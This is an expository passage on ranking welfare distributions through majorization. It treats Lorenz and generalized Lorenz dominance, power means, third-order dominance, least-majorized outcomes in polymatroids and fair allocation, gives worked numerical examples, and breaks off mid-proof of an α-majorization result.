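The outcomes (2, 2, 8) and (1, 4, 7) both total 12, but their prefix sums cross. They are 2, 4 and 12 for the first outcome and 1, 5 and 12 for the second. A planner who looks only at the worst-off person chooses (2, 2, 8), while one who looks at the combined utility of the two worst-off people chooses (1, 4, 7). The same kind of disagreement arises for every pair that dominance does not rank, because each prefix sum is itself a welfare function in the class.

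Planners with more conventional welfare functions disagree too. According to Schwartz and Winship, Atkinson showed that whenever two Lorenz curves cross, there are two inequality measures that respect progressive transfers but rank the distributions in opposite ways.

### The exponent at which the choice switches

Power means, which run from the average at p = 1 toward the minimum as p falls, show where planners part ways over (2, 2, 8) and (1, 4, 7):

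| Exponent p | (2, 2, 8) | (1, 4, 7) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 4.000 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 3.817 | 3.825 | (1, 4, 7) |
| 0.622 | 3.660 | 3.660 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 3.556 | 3.542 | (2, 2, 8) |
| 0 | 3.175 | 3.037 | (2, 2, 8) |
| −1 | 2.667 | 2.154 | (2, 2, 8) |

For p between 0 and 1, the outcome with the larger sum of pth powers has the higher power mean. The choice therefore depends on the sign of

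D(p) = (2^p + 2^p + 8^p) − (1^p + 4^p + 7^p).

D is about +0.0002 at p = 0.62 and −0.0008 at p = 0.63, and it reaches zero at about 0.622. It is also zero at p = 0, where every term equals 1, and at p = 1, where the totals are equal. With the bases in increasing order (1, 2, 4, 7, 8), the coefficients are −1, 2, −1, −1 and 1. They change sign three times, so by a version of Descartes' rule of signs, D has no other zeros. Therefore (2, 2, 8) has the higher power mean for every p below about 0.622, and (1, 4, 7) has it for every p between there and 1.

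At the switch point, a small gain to one person counts about 1.3 times as much as the same gain to someone with twice the utility. Planners who use power means and give the worse-off person more weight than this choose (2, 2, 8).

The ranking of real distributions can also depend on p. In Kuznets's figures for around 1950, the poorest fifth received 7.8 percent of income in India and 4.8 percent in the United States, but the richest twentieth received 33.5 percent in India and 20.4 percent in the United States. Schwartz and Winship computed Atkinson's index, which is the fraction by which a power mean with exponent p falls short of the average. At p = 0, the index is 0.295 for India and 0.242 for the United States, so India is more unequal. At p = −1, the United States is more unequal, with an index of 0.420 compared with India's 0.397. Based on the income shares, the ranking reverses at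 about p = −0.7.

Power means can also all rank a pair the same way when neither outcome dominates. For example, (2, 2, 20) has a higher power mean than (1, 4, 4) for every p ≤ 1. But the two worst-off people have a total of 4 in (2, 2, 20) and 5 in (1, 4, 4), so neither outcome dominates. Trying many exponents and finding no reversal therefore does not establish dominance.

### How often income distributions cross

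In the Kuznets data, which Atkinson used in 1970, Lorenz curves rank only 16 of the 66 pairs of countries. The curves cross just once in all but a few of the other 50 pairs, which matters for the tests below. Schwartz and Winship say that, in their experience, these data are not unusual.

Those comparisons ignore average income. Generalized Lorenz curves take it into account and rank many more pairs. Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* cites results by Bishop, Formby and Thistle in which these curves ranked about 82 to 84 percent of the pairs in two international data sets. Bishop, Formby and Smith's *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty* (1993) later compared ten Western countries (45 pairs), using statistical tests to allow for sampling error.

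| Data | Test | Share of pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 12 countries, around 1950 (Schwartz and Winship) | Lorenz curves | 24% |
| Two international data sets (Moore) | Entry by entry | 75–78% |
| Two international data sets (Moore) | Generalized Lorenz curves | 82–84% |
| Ten Western countries (Bishop and colleagues) | Entry by entry | More than 50% |
| Ten Western countries (Bishop and colleagues) | Generalized Lorenz curves | More than 75% |

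Agreement about equality accounts for little of the high rates in the two international data sets. At least three-quarters of the pairs there pass the entry-by-entry test, in which one country has a higher income at every rank, and concavity adds only a few percentage points. Among the ten Western countries it adds about 25 points, perhaps because their average incomes were closer together. Choices about how to divide a roughly fixed amount are more like the Kuznets comparisons, because neither option can come out ahead simply by having more to share.

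Bishop and colleagues ranked up to 98 percent of the pairs when they looked only at the lower part of each distribution, as is appropriate for measuring poverty. The same restriction ranks (2, 2, 8) above (1, 4, 7) in the first example, because its total shortfall is no larger for any poverty line up to 3. At a line of 4 the order reverses, since the shortfall is 4 in (2, 2, 8) and 3 in (1, 4, 7).

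### Giving more weight to transfers lower down

A progressive transfer between people with utilities of 1 and 3 seems more urgent than one of the same size between people with utilities of 101 and 103. Third-order dominance adds this judgment, which dominance does not require, and so ranks more pairs of outcomes.

For a planner who adds up contributions g(u_i), concavity requires the value of another unit to fall as utility rises. The extra condition is that it falls more and more slowly, so g' must be positive, decreasing and convex. The square root and the logarithm satisfy this condition, as does every power mean with p ≤ 1, but a function that counts utility only up to a cap does not.

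Ordinary dominance of x over y requires that, for every threshold γ, the total shortfall below γ be no larger in x than in y. Third-order dominance requires the same for the sum of the squared shortfalls.

The vectors (2, 3, 7) and (1, 5, 6) have prefix sums 2, 5, 12 and 1, 6, 12, so neither dominates the other. The sum of squared shortfalls below γ is never larger for (2, 3, 7), whatever the value of γ. At γ = 5, for example, it is 9 + 4 = 13, compared with 16 for (1, 5, 6). Every planner who satisfies the extra condition therefore rates (2, 3, 7) at least as high.

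When two outcomes have equal totals and their Lorenz curves cross once, the outcome with the higher curve at the bottom dominates the other to third order exactly when its variance is no larger, so there is no need to check every threshold. As the threshold γ rises from the lowest utility, this outcome's lead in squared shortfalls accumulates from the differences in ordinary shortfalls, which favor it at first and then, after a single change of sign, favor the other outcome. The lead therefore grows and then shrinks, so if it is nonnegative at the end, it is nonnegative at every threshold. The final lead is the difference between the two sums of squares, which for equal totals is proportional to the difference in variance.

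The squares sum to 62 for both (2, 3, 7) and (1, 5, 6), so (2, 3, 7) passes. In the first example, they sum to 72 for (2, 2, 8) and only 66 for (1, 4, 7), so (2, 2, 8) fails. The vector (1, 4, 7) also fails, because its minimum is lower. Neither could have passed, since power means meet the extra condition but do not all rank that pair the same way.

Among the Kuznets countries, the condition ranks the United States above Sweden in equality of income shares. The American Lorenz curve is higher until near the top, where the richest twentieth had 20.4 percent of income, compared with 20.1 percent in Sweden. The coefficient of variation, which replaces the variance when incomes are divided by their average, was 0.847 in the United States and 0.872 in Sweden. The condition does not rank India against the United States, because India's curve is higher at the bottom but its coefficient of variation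 is much larger.

The additional premise is easier to judge from the changes it approves. Going from (1, 5, 6) to (2, 3, 7) takes 2 units from the middle person and gives 1 to the poorest, a progressive transfer, and 1 to the richest, a regressive one. Third-order dominance requires planners to accept the combination because the progressive transfer occurs lower down and the two transfers together leave the variance unchanged. Someone who accepts every progressive transfer can still reject this change, for example because they care most about the combined utility of the two worst-off, which falls from 6 to 5.

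### A version based on rank

Generalized Gini functions weight people by their rank, so for them "lower down" has to mean a lower rank. The corresponding condition is that the weights fall fastest at the bottom:

w1 − w2 ≥ w2 − w3 ≥ ... ≥ w_{n−1} − wn.

The test then uses running totals of the prefix sums. Outcome x ranks at least as high as y if P_1 + ... + P_k is at least as large for x as for y for every k from 1 to n − 1, and P_n is too. When P_n is equal for both outcomes and the curves cross once, x passes if its curve is higher at the bottom and its Gini coefficient is no larger than y's.

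This version does rank the first example. (2, 2, 8) passes because its running totals are 2 and 6, while those of (1, 4, 7) are 1 and 6. Going from (1, 4, 7) to (2, 2, 8) again takes 2 units from the middle person and gives 1 to each of the others. A rank-based planner judges this change exactly as in the other pair, because the same ranks gain and lose. A planner who adds up contributions also considers the distances between people. In (1, 4, 7) the richest person is far ahead of the middle one, so the regressive transfer from the middle person to the richest does more damage.

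People who agree that transfers matter more lower down can therefore still disagree about what "lower down" means. According to Aaberge and colleagues, Atkinson's 1970 paper showed a related result, that the Gini coefficient is most sensitive to transfers in the middle of a typical income distribution. Many people have similar incomes there, so a transfer across a given income gap passes more ranks.

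Further conditions of the same kind rank still more pairs. *Ranking Intersecting Lorenz Curves* (2008) constructs two sequences of such criteria for income shares, in which each criterion ranks every pair that the previous one ranks. As the rankings become more complete, one sequence approaches a criterion that depends only on the worst-off person's share, and the other approaches one that depends only on the best-off person's share.

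### Requiring a minimum aversion to inequality

Another approach is to consider only planners who care about equality to at least a stated degree. Suppose each planner ranks outcomes by the sum of g(u_i), where g is at least as concave as the logarithm, meaning that g(u) = h(ln u) for some increasing concave h. These planners all agree exactly when the logarithms of the utilities in one outcome dominate those in the other. Since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying utilities, the test compares products of the k smallest utilities instead of sums.

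For (2, 2, 8) these products are 2, 4 and 32, and for (1, 4, 7) they are 1, 4 and 28. Each product for (2, 2, 8) is at least as large as its counterpart, so every planner in the restricted class rates (2, 2, 8) at least as high. *Transfer principles and relative inequality aversion a majorization approach* (2003) characterizes the rankings that result from two such minimum standards, ln u and −1/u. The stricter standard, −1/u, leads to comparing sums of reciprocals.

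The logarithm is the weakest standard in the power family that ranks this pair. Power means favor (2, 2, 8) for every p below 0.622. But if g only has to be at least as concave as u^p for some p above 0, the class also includes functions that are not power means, and some of these favor (1, 4, 7). For example, the square root with its value capped at 2 is at least as concave as the square root, and it gives 4.83 for (2, 2, 8) and 5 for (1, 4, 7). Restricting planners to power means with a low exponent is therefore a much stronger assumption than setting a minimum degree of concavity.

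Under the logarithmic standard, a small gain to someone with half the utility of another person must count at least twice as much. Planners must also accept transfers that reduce total utility. For example, moving from (1, 4, 7) to (2, 2, 7) doubles the worst-off person's utility and halves the second person's, so one gains 1 unit while the other loses 2. Adding 1 unit to the best-off person's utility then gives (2, 2, 8). Under the standard −1/u, a small gain to someone with half the utility counts at least four times as much, which allows even larger losses.

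A minimum standard can resolve a dispute involving a utilitarian, who simply adds up utilities, only by excluding the utilitarian's ranking. For example, (2, 2, 2) ranks above (1, 2, 4) under the logarithmic standard, although its total is 6 rather than 7. Third-order dominance never ranks a vector with a smaller total above one with a larger total.

Products also need a meaningful zero, which dominance and third-order dominance do not. If we add 10 to every utility in the first example, the products of the two smallest become 144 for (12, 12, 18) and 154 for (11, 14, 17), and the pair is unranked again. Here is how the tests apply to three pairs:

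| Test | (2, 2, 8) and (1, 4, 7) | (2, 3, 7) and (1, 5, 6) | (12, 13, 17) and (11, 15, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Third-order dominance | Unranked | (2, 3, 7) | (12, 13, 17) |
| Rank-based version | (2, 2, 8) | (2, 3, 7) | (12, 13, 17) |
| At least as concave as ln u | (2, 2, 8) | (2, 3, 7) | Unranked |

Neither third-order dominance nor the logarithmic standard includes the other, so choosing between them is an ethical decision too.

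### Is an unranked pair a failure of the criterion?

Schwartz and Winship call the theory behind Lorenz comparisons incomplete and conclude from the 50 crossing pairs that it must be extended to be used more widely. Their reason is that a researcher relating inequality to economic growth needs a number for every country, and a planner has to choose even when the curves cross. Moore also considers the remaining unranked cases important and uses the geometric mean to rank distributions.

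The opposite view is that the criterion need not rank outcomes when neither dominates the other. Le Breton observes that two experts will agree about distributions that Lorenz curves rank and will generally disagree about the others. If so, a complete ranking adopts one expert's judgment rather than finding an answer that dominance missed. The World Bank book *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* similarly notes that when generalized Lorenz curves cross, the ranking depends on how the analyst summarizes incomes. Atkinson argued that every measure of inequality rests on some concept of social welfare, which leaves no neutral way to rank the remaining distributions.

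Disagreement between measures can also be informative. Kuznets found that richer countries had lower Gini coefficients than poorer ones but about the same standard deviation of log income, which is more sensitive to the bottom of the distribution. From both results, he concluded that economic development was associated with less inequality at the top but not at the bottom, which no single index could have shown.

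An unranked pair is not a tie. If (2, 2, 8) and (1, 4, 7) were equally good, then (2, 2, 8.1), which is better than (2, 2, 8), would also be better than (1, 4, 7). But its two worst-off people have only 4 in total, compared with 5 in (1, 4, 7), so this pair is unranked too. A planner who treated both unranked pairs as ties would have to call (2, 2, 8.1) and (2, 2, 8) equally good, although the first is better.

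Whether an unranked pair reflects real disagreement depends on the views of the people involved. If they all use power means with p ≤ 1, they all prefer (2, 2, 20) to (1, 4, 4), even though the criterion leaves that pair unranked. Narrowing the class of welfare functions is then justified, because the extra premise describes views they already hold. It is harder to justify when its only purpose is to obtain a ranking. Magdalou and Moyes take an intermediate position in *Social Welfare, Inequality and Deprivation*, treating generalized Lorenz dominance as a first step that further criteria can supplement.

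Planners who can't put off a choice can still state the premise they disagree about. If they use power means, they would choose (2, 2, 8) when p is below 0.622 and (1, 4, 7) when it is higher. They then need to settle only whether a gain to someone with half as much utility as another person should count more or less than 1.3 times as much as the same gain to that other person.

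## When is a single feasible outcome best for all these welfare functions?

A planner usually chooses from more than two feasible outcomes. If one of them dominates all the others, planners with different welfare functions can still agree on it. Such an outcome is least-majorized, meaning that for every k, its prefix sum P_k is the largest of any feasible outcome.

Leximin agrees with dominance, so a least-majorized outcome must be a leximin outcome. To look for one, we can find the leximin outcome and check whether its other prefix sums are as large as possible.

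### A feasible set with no best outcome

Goel and Meyerson give an example with three people. Their utilities are nonnegative, add up to 6, and must satisfy 2u1 + u2 ≤ 3.

If everyone has at least m, then 2u1 + u2 is at least 3m, so m cannot exceed 1. A minimum of 1 requires u1 = u2 = 1, which leaves 4 for the third person. The leximin outcome is therefore (1, 1, 4), where the two worst-off people have 2 in total. But (0, 3, 3) is also feasible, and there the two worst-off people have 3 in total, so (1, 1, 4) is not least-majorized. No other outcome is either, because all the others have a minimum below 1.

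The constraint creates this conflict by making utility for the first person expensive. When it binds, the feasible outcomes are (t, 3 − 2t, 3 + t), so each unit that the first person gains costs the second person 2 units, and the third person gets the other unit. For t between 0 and 1, P_1 is t and P_2 is 3 − t, so raising one lowers the other. Different symmetric concave functions choose different values of t:

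| What the planner optimizes | Chosen outcome | P_1 | P_2 | P_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | (1, 1, 4) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Highest geometric mean | (0.82, 1.35, 3.82) | 0.82 | 2.18 | 6 |
| Lowest sum of squares | (0.5, 2, 3.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Highest total for the two worst-off | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The best compromise, (0.75, 1.5, 3.75), reaches at least three-quarters of the largest feasible value of every prefix sum.

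### Polymatroids

A least-majorized outcome always exists when the feasible set is a polymatroid. A polymatroid consists of all nonnegative vectors in which the total of each group S is at most a cap f(S). The empty group has a cap of 0, and the caps must meet two conditions. Adding people to a group never lowers its cap, and a new member raises the cap of a larger group by no more than that of a smaller group inside it:

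f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) whenever S is contained in T and i is in neither.

Mathematicians call a function with this property of diminishing returns submodular.

For example, suppose a main pipe with a capacity of 12 supplies water to Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. Ann and Bob share a branch with a capacity of 4. Ann's own pipe can carry only 1, and Carol's can carry 5. No other pipe limits the flow. A group's cap is the most water that can reach its members together. Adding Bob to an empty group raises the cap by 4. Adding him to a group with only Ann raises it by 3, because the two share a branch. Adding him to a group of Carol and Dan does not raise it, because they can already use the main pipe's full capacity.

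The following algorithm finds the least-majorized outcome:

1. Divide each group's cap by its number of members, and find the group with the lowest result. If several groups tie, take the largest.
2. Give each member of this group that amount.
3. Reduce the caps of the remaining people. If S is everyone who already has a share, the new cap of a remaining group T is f(S ∪ T) − f(S).
4. Repeat with the remaining people until everyone has a share.

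In the pipe example, it takes three rounds:

| Round | Group with the lowest cap per member | Its current cap | Share of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Carol and Dan | 12 − 4 = 8 | 4 |

The result is (1, 3, 4, 4). An equal split would give everyone 3, but Ann's pipe cannot carry that much.

With two people, there are only three groups to check. Suppose their individual caps are 0.3 and 0.6 and their joint cap is 0.72. Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2024) derive these numbers in *Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection* from a problem of choosing between two candidates. The caps per member are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.36. The first person's is the lowest, so that person gets 0.3. The second person's cap then falls to 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42, which gives the outcome (0.3, 0.42). No feasible outcome has a minimum above 0.3 or a total above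 0.72, so this outcome dominates all the others. If the first person's cap were 0.4 instead, the pair would have the lowest cap per member, and each person would get 0.36.

Checking every group becomes impractical as the number of people grows, because n people form 2^n − 1 groups. Satoru Fujishige's decomposition algorithm avoids this by starting from an equal split of the total and finding the group whose equal shares exceed its cap by the most, if any group's do. It gives that group exactly its cap, gives everyone else the rest, and solves the two parts separately. In the pipe example, an equal split gives everyone 3, which exceeds the cap of Ann and Bob by 2. They therefore divide 4, while Carol and Dan divide 8. Ann's pipe limits her to 1, so the algorithm also splits Ann from Bob, and the result is again (1, 3, 4, 4). The group at each step can be found efficiently because the caps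 are submodular.

### Why the algorithm's outcome dominates

Let x be the algorithm's outcome, and let C_j be the group of people who have received a share by the end of round j. The shares in C_j add up to exactly the group's cap, f(C_j). Shares never fall from one round to the next. If they did, the groups from those two rounds combined would have had a lower cap per member than the earlier group alone, and the algorithm would have chosen the combined group in the earlier round.

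The people in C_j are therefore the worst-off people in x. If there are k of them, P_k(x) = f(C_j). In any other feasible outcome y, the same k people have at most f(C_j) in total, and the k worst-off people in y have no more in total than these k people do. So P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) at the end of each round.

For values of k between the ends of rounds, we can compare the generalized Lorenz curves of x and y. Everyone who receives a share in the same round gets the same amount, so the curve of x is a straight line from the end of one round to the end of the next. The curve of y never gets less steep, because it adds utilities in order from worst-off to best-off. So if it is no higher than the straight line at both ends, it cannot rise above the line in between. Hence P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k.

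Diminishing returns ensure that x is feasible. For any group T, the members who receive a share in a given round get no more in total than they add to the cap of everyone served earlier, because the algorithm chose the lowest cap per member. By diminishing returns, they would add at least as much to the cap of only those members of T who were served earlier. Adding up the rounds shows that T receives at most f(T) in total.

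The three-person example fails at this last step. The first person can have at most 1.5, the first two together at most 3, and all three together at most 6. With these caps, the algorithm gives (1.5, 1.5, 3), which dominates every feasible outcome. But it is not feasible itself, because 2u1 + u2 is then 4.5. Caps on group totals cannot represent a constraint that counts one person's utility twice.

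In a polymatroid, one can also recognize the best outcome without running the algorithm. Frank and Murota (2022) show in *Decreasing Minimization on Base-Polyhedra* that an outcome that uses up the total cap is the leximin one exactly when no transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is feasible. This test is not enough in the three-person set, because (1, 1, 4), (0, 3, 3) and all the outcomes between them pass it.

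The same outcome has the smallest sum of squares among those that use up the total cap, so a standard quadratic program can find it. Frank and Murota call these coincidences surprising because they fail when outcomes must satisfy two such systems of caps at once.

### What can go wrong with two systems of caps

Suppose Ann and Carol must divide 4 units, and Bob and Dan must divide 2. The fairest outcome, in the order Ann, Bob, Carol, Dan, is (2, 1, 2, 1). Under a different rule, Ann and Dan divide 4 units, and Bob and Carol divide 2, so the fairest outcome is (2, 1, 1, 2). Under either rule alone, the feasible outcomes are the outcomes of a polymatroid that use up its total cap.

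If both rules apply, the feasible outcomes are (a, a − 2, 4 − a, 4 − a) for a between 2 and 4. The minimum is highest at a = 3, which gives (3, 1, 1, 1). But a = 2 gives (2, 0, 2, 2), where the three worst-off people have 4 in total instead of 3. Both outcomes come from an example in Frank and Murota (2018), *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II*, with 1 added to every entry. Moving from the first to the second takes 1 unit each from Ann and Bob and gives 1 each to Carol and Dan. Either transfer alone would break one of the rules, so the fair transfer from Ann can happen only together with the unfair one from Bob.

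### Flows from a single source

The pipe example is a case of a general result. In 1974, Nimrod Megiddo proved that in any network, the amounts that can flow from a single source to several destinations form a polymatroid. Every such network therefore has a least-majorized flow. Banerjee and colleagues trace this conclusion to a 1971 paper by Arthur Veinott, where it is implicit.

With several sources, there may be no single outcome that is best for all these welfare functions, even in a very small network. Suppose one link runs from A to B and another from B to C, and each can carry 1 unit. Ann sends data from A to B, Carol from B to C, and Bob from A to C. Giving everyone ½ unit maximizes the minimum, for a total of 1.5. Giving Bob nothing and Ann and Carol 1 unit each brings the total to 2, because Bob uses both links and each unit he gives up lets Ann and Carol gain 1 unit each. The caps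 on each group's total also lack diminishing returns. Adding Carol to Bob leaves the cap at 1, while adding her to Ann and Bob raises it from 1 to 2.

Veinott's paper also allowed for unequal claims, using the weighted form of majorization. The algorithm then finds the lowest cap per unit of claim. In the two-person example with caps 0.3, 0.6 and 0.72, suppose the second person's claim is twice the first's. The caps per unit of claim are 0.3 for the first person, 0.3 for the second and 0.24 for the pair. The pair has the lowest, so each person gets 0.24 per unit of claim, and the result is (0.24, 0.48).

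### Cooperative games and shared work

In 1980, Fujishige extended the study of leximin from flows to general polymatroids. The economists Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray reached the same outcome from game theory in 1989. Arie Tamir later proved that a least-majorized outcome exists for a wider class of sets. According to Frank and Murota, he credited Dutta and Ray with the first existence proof.

In a cooperative game, each group of players can secure some value by acting alone. The core is the set of divisions of the full value in which every group gets at least as much as it can secure alone. A game is convex if a player adds at least as much value by joining a larger group as by joining any smaller group inside it. The core of a convex game has the same structure as the set of outcomes that use up the total cap in a polymatroid.

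For example, suppose three players can earn 12 together, the first two can earn 9 without the third, and no other group can earn anything. An equal split of (4, 4, 4) gives the first two only 8, so they would do better by leaving. They need at least 9, so the third player can get at most 3. The algorithm chooses (4.5, 4.5, 3), which is the fairest division in which nobody has a reason to leave.

The core sets floors rather than caps on group totals, and we can also run the algorithm directly on floors, starting with the group that has the highest floor per member. Chan and Ma (2025), in *Density Decomposition in Dual-Modular Optimization*, note that computer scientists have rediscovered this procedure many times. One case is dividing up tasks that can each be done by either of two people. Suppose every pair among four people shares a task, and a fifth person shares one task with one of the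 four. Only the four can do the 6 tasks they share, so their floor is 1.5 tasks each, which is higher than the 1.4 for all five people. If tasks are divisible, the four do 1.5 each and the fifth does the other task.

### Indivisible goods

When people divide whole items, exact equality is often impossible, but a least-majorized outcome still exists if the feasible outcomes are the whole-number points of a polymatroid with whole-number caps. *Egalitarian solution for games with discrete side payment* (2020) states this result for outcomes whose utilities add up to the total cap. For example, the best ways to divide 7 identical items among three people are (2, 2, 3) and its rearrangements. Frank and Murota show that each person's utility in such an outcome equals their utility in the divisible problem, rounded up or down. In this example, each person's utility in the divisible problem is 7/3,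 which rounds to 2 or 3.

This structure arises when people have matroid-rank valuations. Each additional item is then worth either 0 or 1 to a person, and an item worth 0 stays worth 0 as the person receives more items. Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations*, give the example of students choosing courses. A student may want two courses that meet at the same time but can take only one, so having places in both is worth no more than having one. The cap for any group is the most value its members could get if all the items went to them.

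Benabbou and colleagues prove that with such valuations, every allocation that wastes no value has the highest possible total. If one of these allocations is not leximin, a chain of exchanges can improve it. One person takes an item from another, who replaces it with an item from someone else, and so on. The chain gives one person 1 more unit, takes 1 unit from someone who had at least 2 more than that person, and leaves everyone else as well off as before. This is a progressive transfer, so it raises every symmetric, strictly concave function.

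As a result, leximin and maximum Nash welfare choose the same allocations. If the available items cannot give everyone a positive utility, the product of utilities is always 0, so Benabbou and colleagues define maximum Nash welfare as first maximizing the number of people with positive utility and then maximizing the product of those people's utilities. Maximizing any symmetric, strictly concave function among the allocations with the highest total utility also selects the same allocations. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) proves that these allocations dominate all others.

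An allocation can maximize total utility and be envy-free without being best for all these welfare functions. In an example from Benabbou and colleagues, two groups divide six items and get utilities of 4 and 2. The total is as high as possible, and neither group would prefer the other's items, but another allocation gives both groups 3, which dominates (4, 2).

When several allocations are equally good, the choice among them affects whether people have a reason to be honest. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* shows that a rule can always choose a dominating allocation and still let people gain by lying about what they want, and it gives a rule that avoids this. *Yankee Swap* (2022) describes how a related rule uses a priority order to choose among equally good allocations. If the order is random, nobody envies anyone else's prospects before the order is drawn.

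### When useful items have different values

These results depend on a useful item being worth the same to everyone. Suppose Ann and Bob divide four identical items, each worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob. Both have additive valuations, meaning that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. The main rules now choose different allocations:

| Items for Ann and Bob | Utilities | P_1 | P_2 | Product | Chosen by |
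|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | (3, 3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | Leximin |
| 2 and 2 | (2, 6) | 2 | 8 | 12 | Nash welfare |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 9) | 1 | 10 | 9 | Neither of these nor the sum |
| 0 and 4 | (0, 12) | 0 | 12 | 0 | Sum |

None of these allocations dominates another, just as when two people gained at different rates from a shared resource.

Even when leximin and Nash welfare agree, their choice may not be best for every welfare function. Benabbou and colleagues give an example where Alice, Bob and Charlie can each use one of three items. The first is worth 2 to Alice and to Bob, and nothing to Charlie. The second is worth 1 to Alice and to Bob, and 2.9 to Charlie. The third is worth 0.1 to Charlie and nothing to the others. Leximin and Nash welfare both choose utilities of (2, 1, 0.1), with a total of 3.1. But giving Bob the first item and Charlie the second yields (0, 2, 2.9), with a total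 of 4.9. The two rules agree only because, apart from swapping Alice and Bob, (2, 1, 0.1) is the only outcome that gives everybody something.

*The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* proves that a leximin allocation still dominates all others when each additional item is worth −1, 0 or c, where c is the same positive whole number for everyone. The proof requires diminishing returns. It also requires that the order in which a person receives the items in a bundle does not affect how many of them add each of these values.

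### Which feasible sets always have a best outcome?

A feasible set can have a least-majorized outcome without being a polymatroid. If every outcome has the same total and the equal split is feasible, the equal split is least majorized, whatever the set's shape. Schoot Uiterkamp (2024) points out in *A Characterization of Simultaneous Optimization, Majorization, and (Bi-)Submodular Polyhedra* that a complete description of all sets with a least-majorized outcome therefore seems unlikely.

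Schoot Uiterkamp obtains an exact answer under a stronger requirement. Suppose people already have amounts b = (b1, ..., bn), and the planner chooses what to add. For every b, the feasible set must contain an addition that is best for all these welfare functions.

The theorem covers sets of outcomes that are closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that every average of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. Let C be such a set, and let f(S) be the largest total that group S has in any outcome in C. The following two statements are equivalent:

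1. For every b, some x in C makes x + b dominate y + b for all y in C.
2. The function f is submodular, and C contains every vector whose total is f(N), where N is the whole population, and in which no group S has more than f(S).

Every polymatroid satisfies the second statement. If all outcomes in C have the same total, C must consist of exactly the vectors that the second statement describes. Schoot Uiterkamp also proves a version for whole-number outcomes, in which b takes only whole-number values and C must contain every whole-number point in its convex hull.

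A variant of Goel and Meyerson's example shows why b matters. If the constraint is still 2u1 + u2 ≤ 3 but the three people divide 3 units instead of 6, the equal split (1, 1, 1) is feasible and dominates every other outcome. But if the third person already has 3 units, the possible final utilities are exactly the outcomes in the original example, so there is no best outcome. The set of feasible additions is the same in both cases. Its caps are submodular, but it violates the rest of the second statement because it does not contain (1.5, 1.5, 0), which respects every group's cap and uses up the total.

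To prove that the first statement implies the second, Schoot Uiterkamp chooses values of b so far apart that no feasible addition can change their order from worst-off to best-off. Each prefix sum is then taken over a fixed group of people. A best addition must therefore give the largest possible total to the first person in the order, to the first two together, and so on.

This implies that f is submodular. For any two groups A and B, choose an order that starts with the people in both groups, followed by the rest of A and B. The best addition x for this order attains the caps of A ∩ B and A ∪ B at once. Write x(S) for the total that group S receives. Then

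f(A) + f(B) ≥ x(A) + x(B) = x(A ∩ B) + x(A ∪ B) = f(A ∩ B) + f(A ∪ B),

which is an equivalent way of stating diminishing returns. The best additions for the different orders are also the corners of the set of vectors that the second statement requires. Since C is convex and contains the corners, it contains the whole set.

The failure appears in the example with 3 units when we put the first person at the bottom of the order and the second person next. The first person can get at most 1.5, which requires the second person to get nothing. Together they can get at most 3, but only if the first person gets nothing, so no addition achieves both maximums.

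The theorem also gives a new description of convex games. Schoot Uiterkamp shows that a game is convex exactly when its core has a fairest division and still has one after any change of the common unit and any fixed payments to or from individual players, with each group's value adjusted accordingly. Having a fairest division in the core is not enough by itself, because some games that are not convex also have one.

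In household battery scheduling, b is the electricity that the household uses anyway in each period, and the planner decides how much to charge or discharge. The aim is to even out the load between periods instead of utilities between people. Without energy losses, the feasible schedules meet the theorem's condition, so the schedule that makes the total load as even as possible also has the lowest peak. If charging and discharging waste some energy, the feasible set may not meet the condition, and for some patterns of household use, no single schedule is best for every symmetric convex measure of the load.

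## How close can one outcome come when none is best for all?

Suppose three people's utilities must add up to 6 and satisfy 2u1 + u2 ≤ 3. No outcome dominates all the others, because (1, 1, 4) has the highest minimum but (0, 3, 3) gives more to the two worst-off people combined. A planner can still look for an outcome in which every prefix sum (the total utility of the k worst-off people) is close to its maximum.

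For each k, let B_k be the largest value of P_k over all feasible outcomes. When utilities are nonnegative, an outcome x is α-majorized if P_k(x) ≥ B_k/α for every k. If α = 1, x is least-majorized. If α = 2, every prefix sum of x is at least half its largest feasible value.

### A compromise within a factor of 4/3

In the three-person set, B_1 = 1, B_2 = 3 and B_3 = 6. The worst-off person has at most u1, and the two worst-off have at most u1 + u2, so

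P_1 + P_2 ≤ u1 + (u1 + u2) = 2u1 + u2 ≤ 3.

An α-majorized outcome has P_1 ≥ 1/α and P_2 ≥ 3/α. Adding these gives 4/α ≤ 3, so α is at least 4/3. To reach 4/3 exactly, u1 must be 0.75 and u1 + u2 must be 2.25, which leaves (0.75, 1.5, 3.75) as the only candidate. Its prefix sums are 0.75, 2.25 and 6, so it achieves α = 4/3.

| Outcome | P_1/B_1 | P_2/B_2 | P_3/B_3 | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
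| (1, 1, 4), highest minimum | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0.82, 1.35, 3.82), highest geometric mean | 0.82 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.38 |
| (0.75, 1.5, 3.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 |
| (0.5, 2, 3.5), lowest sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 3, 3), most for the two worst-off | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |

### What the factor guarantees

Goel and Meyerson prove that an outcome x is α-majorized exactly when W(x) ≥ W(y)/α for every feasible y and every symmetric, monotone, concave welfare function W that equals 0 at the zero vector.

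One direction is immediate because each prefix sum is such a function. For the other, suppose x is α-majorized and let y be any feasible vector.

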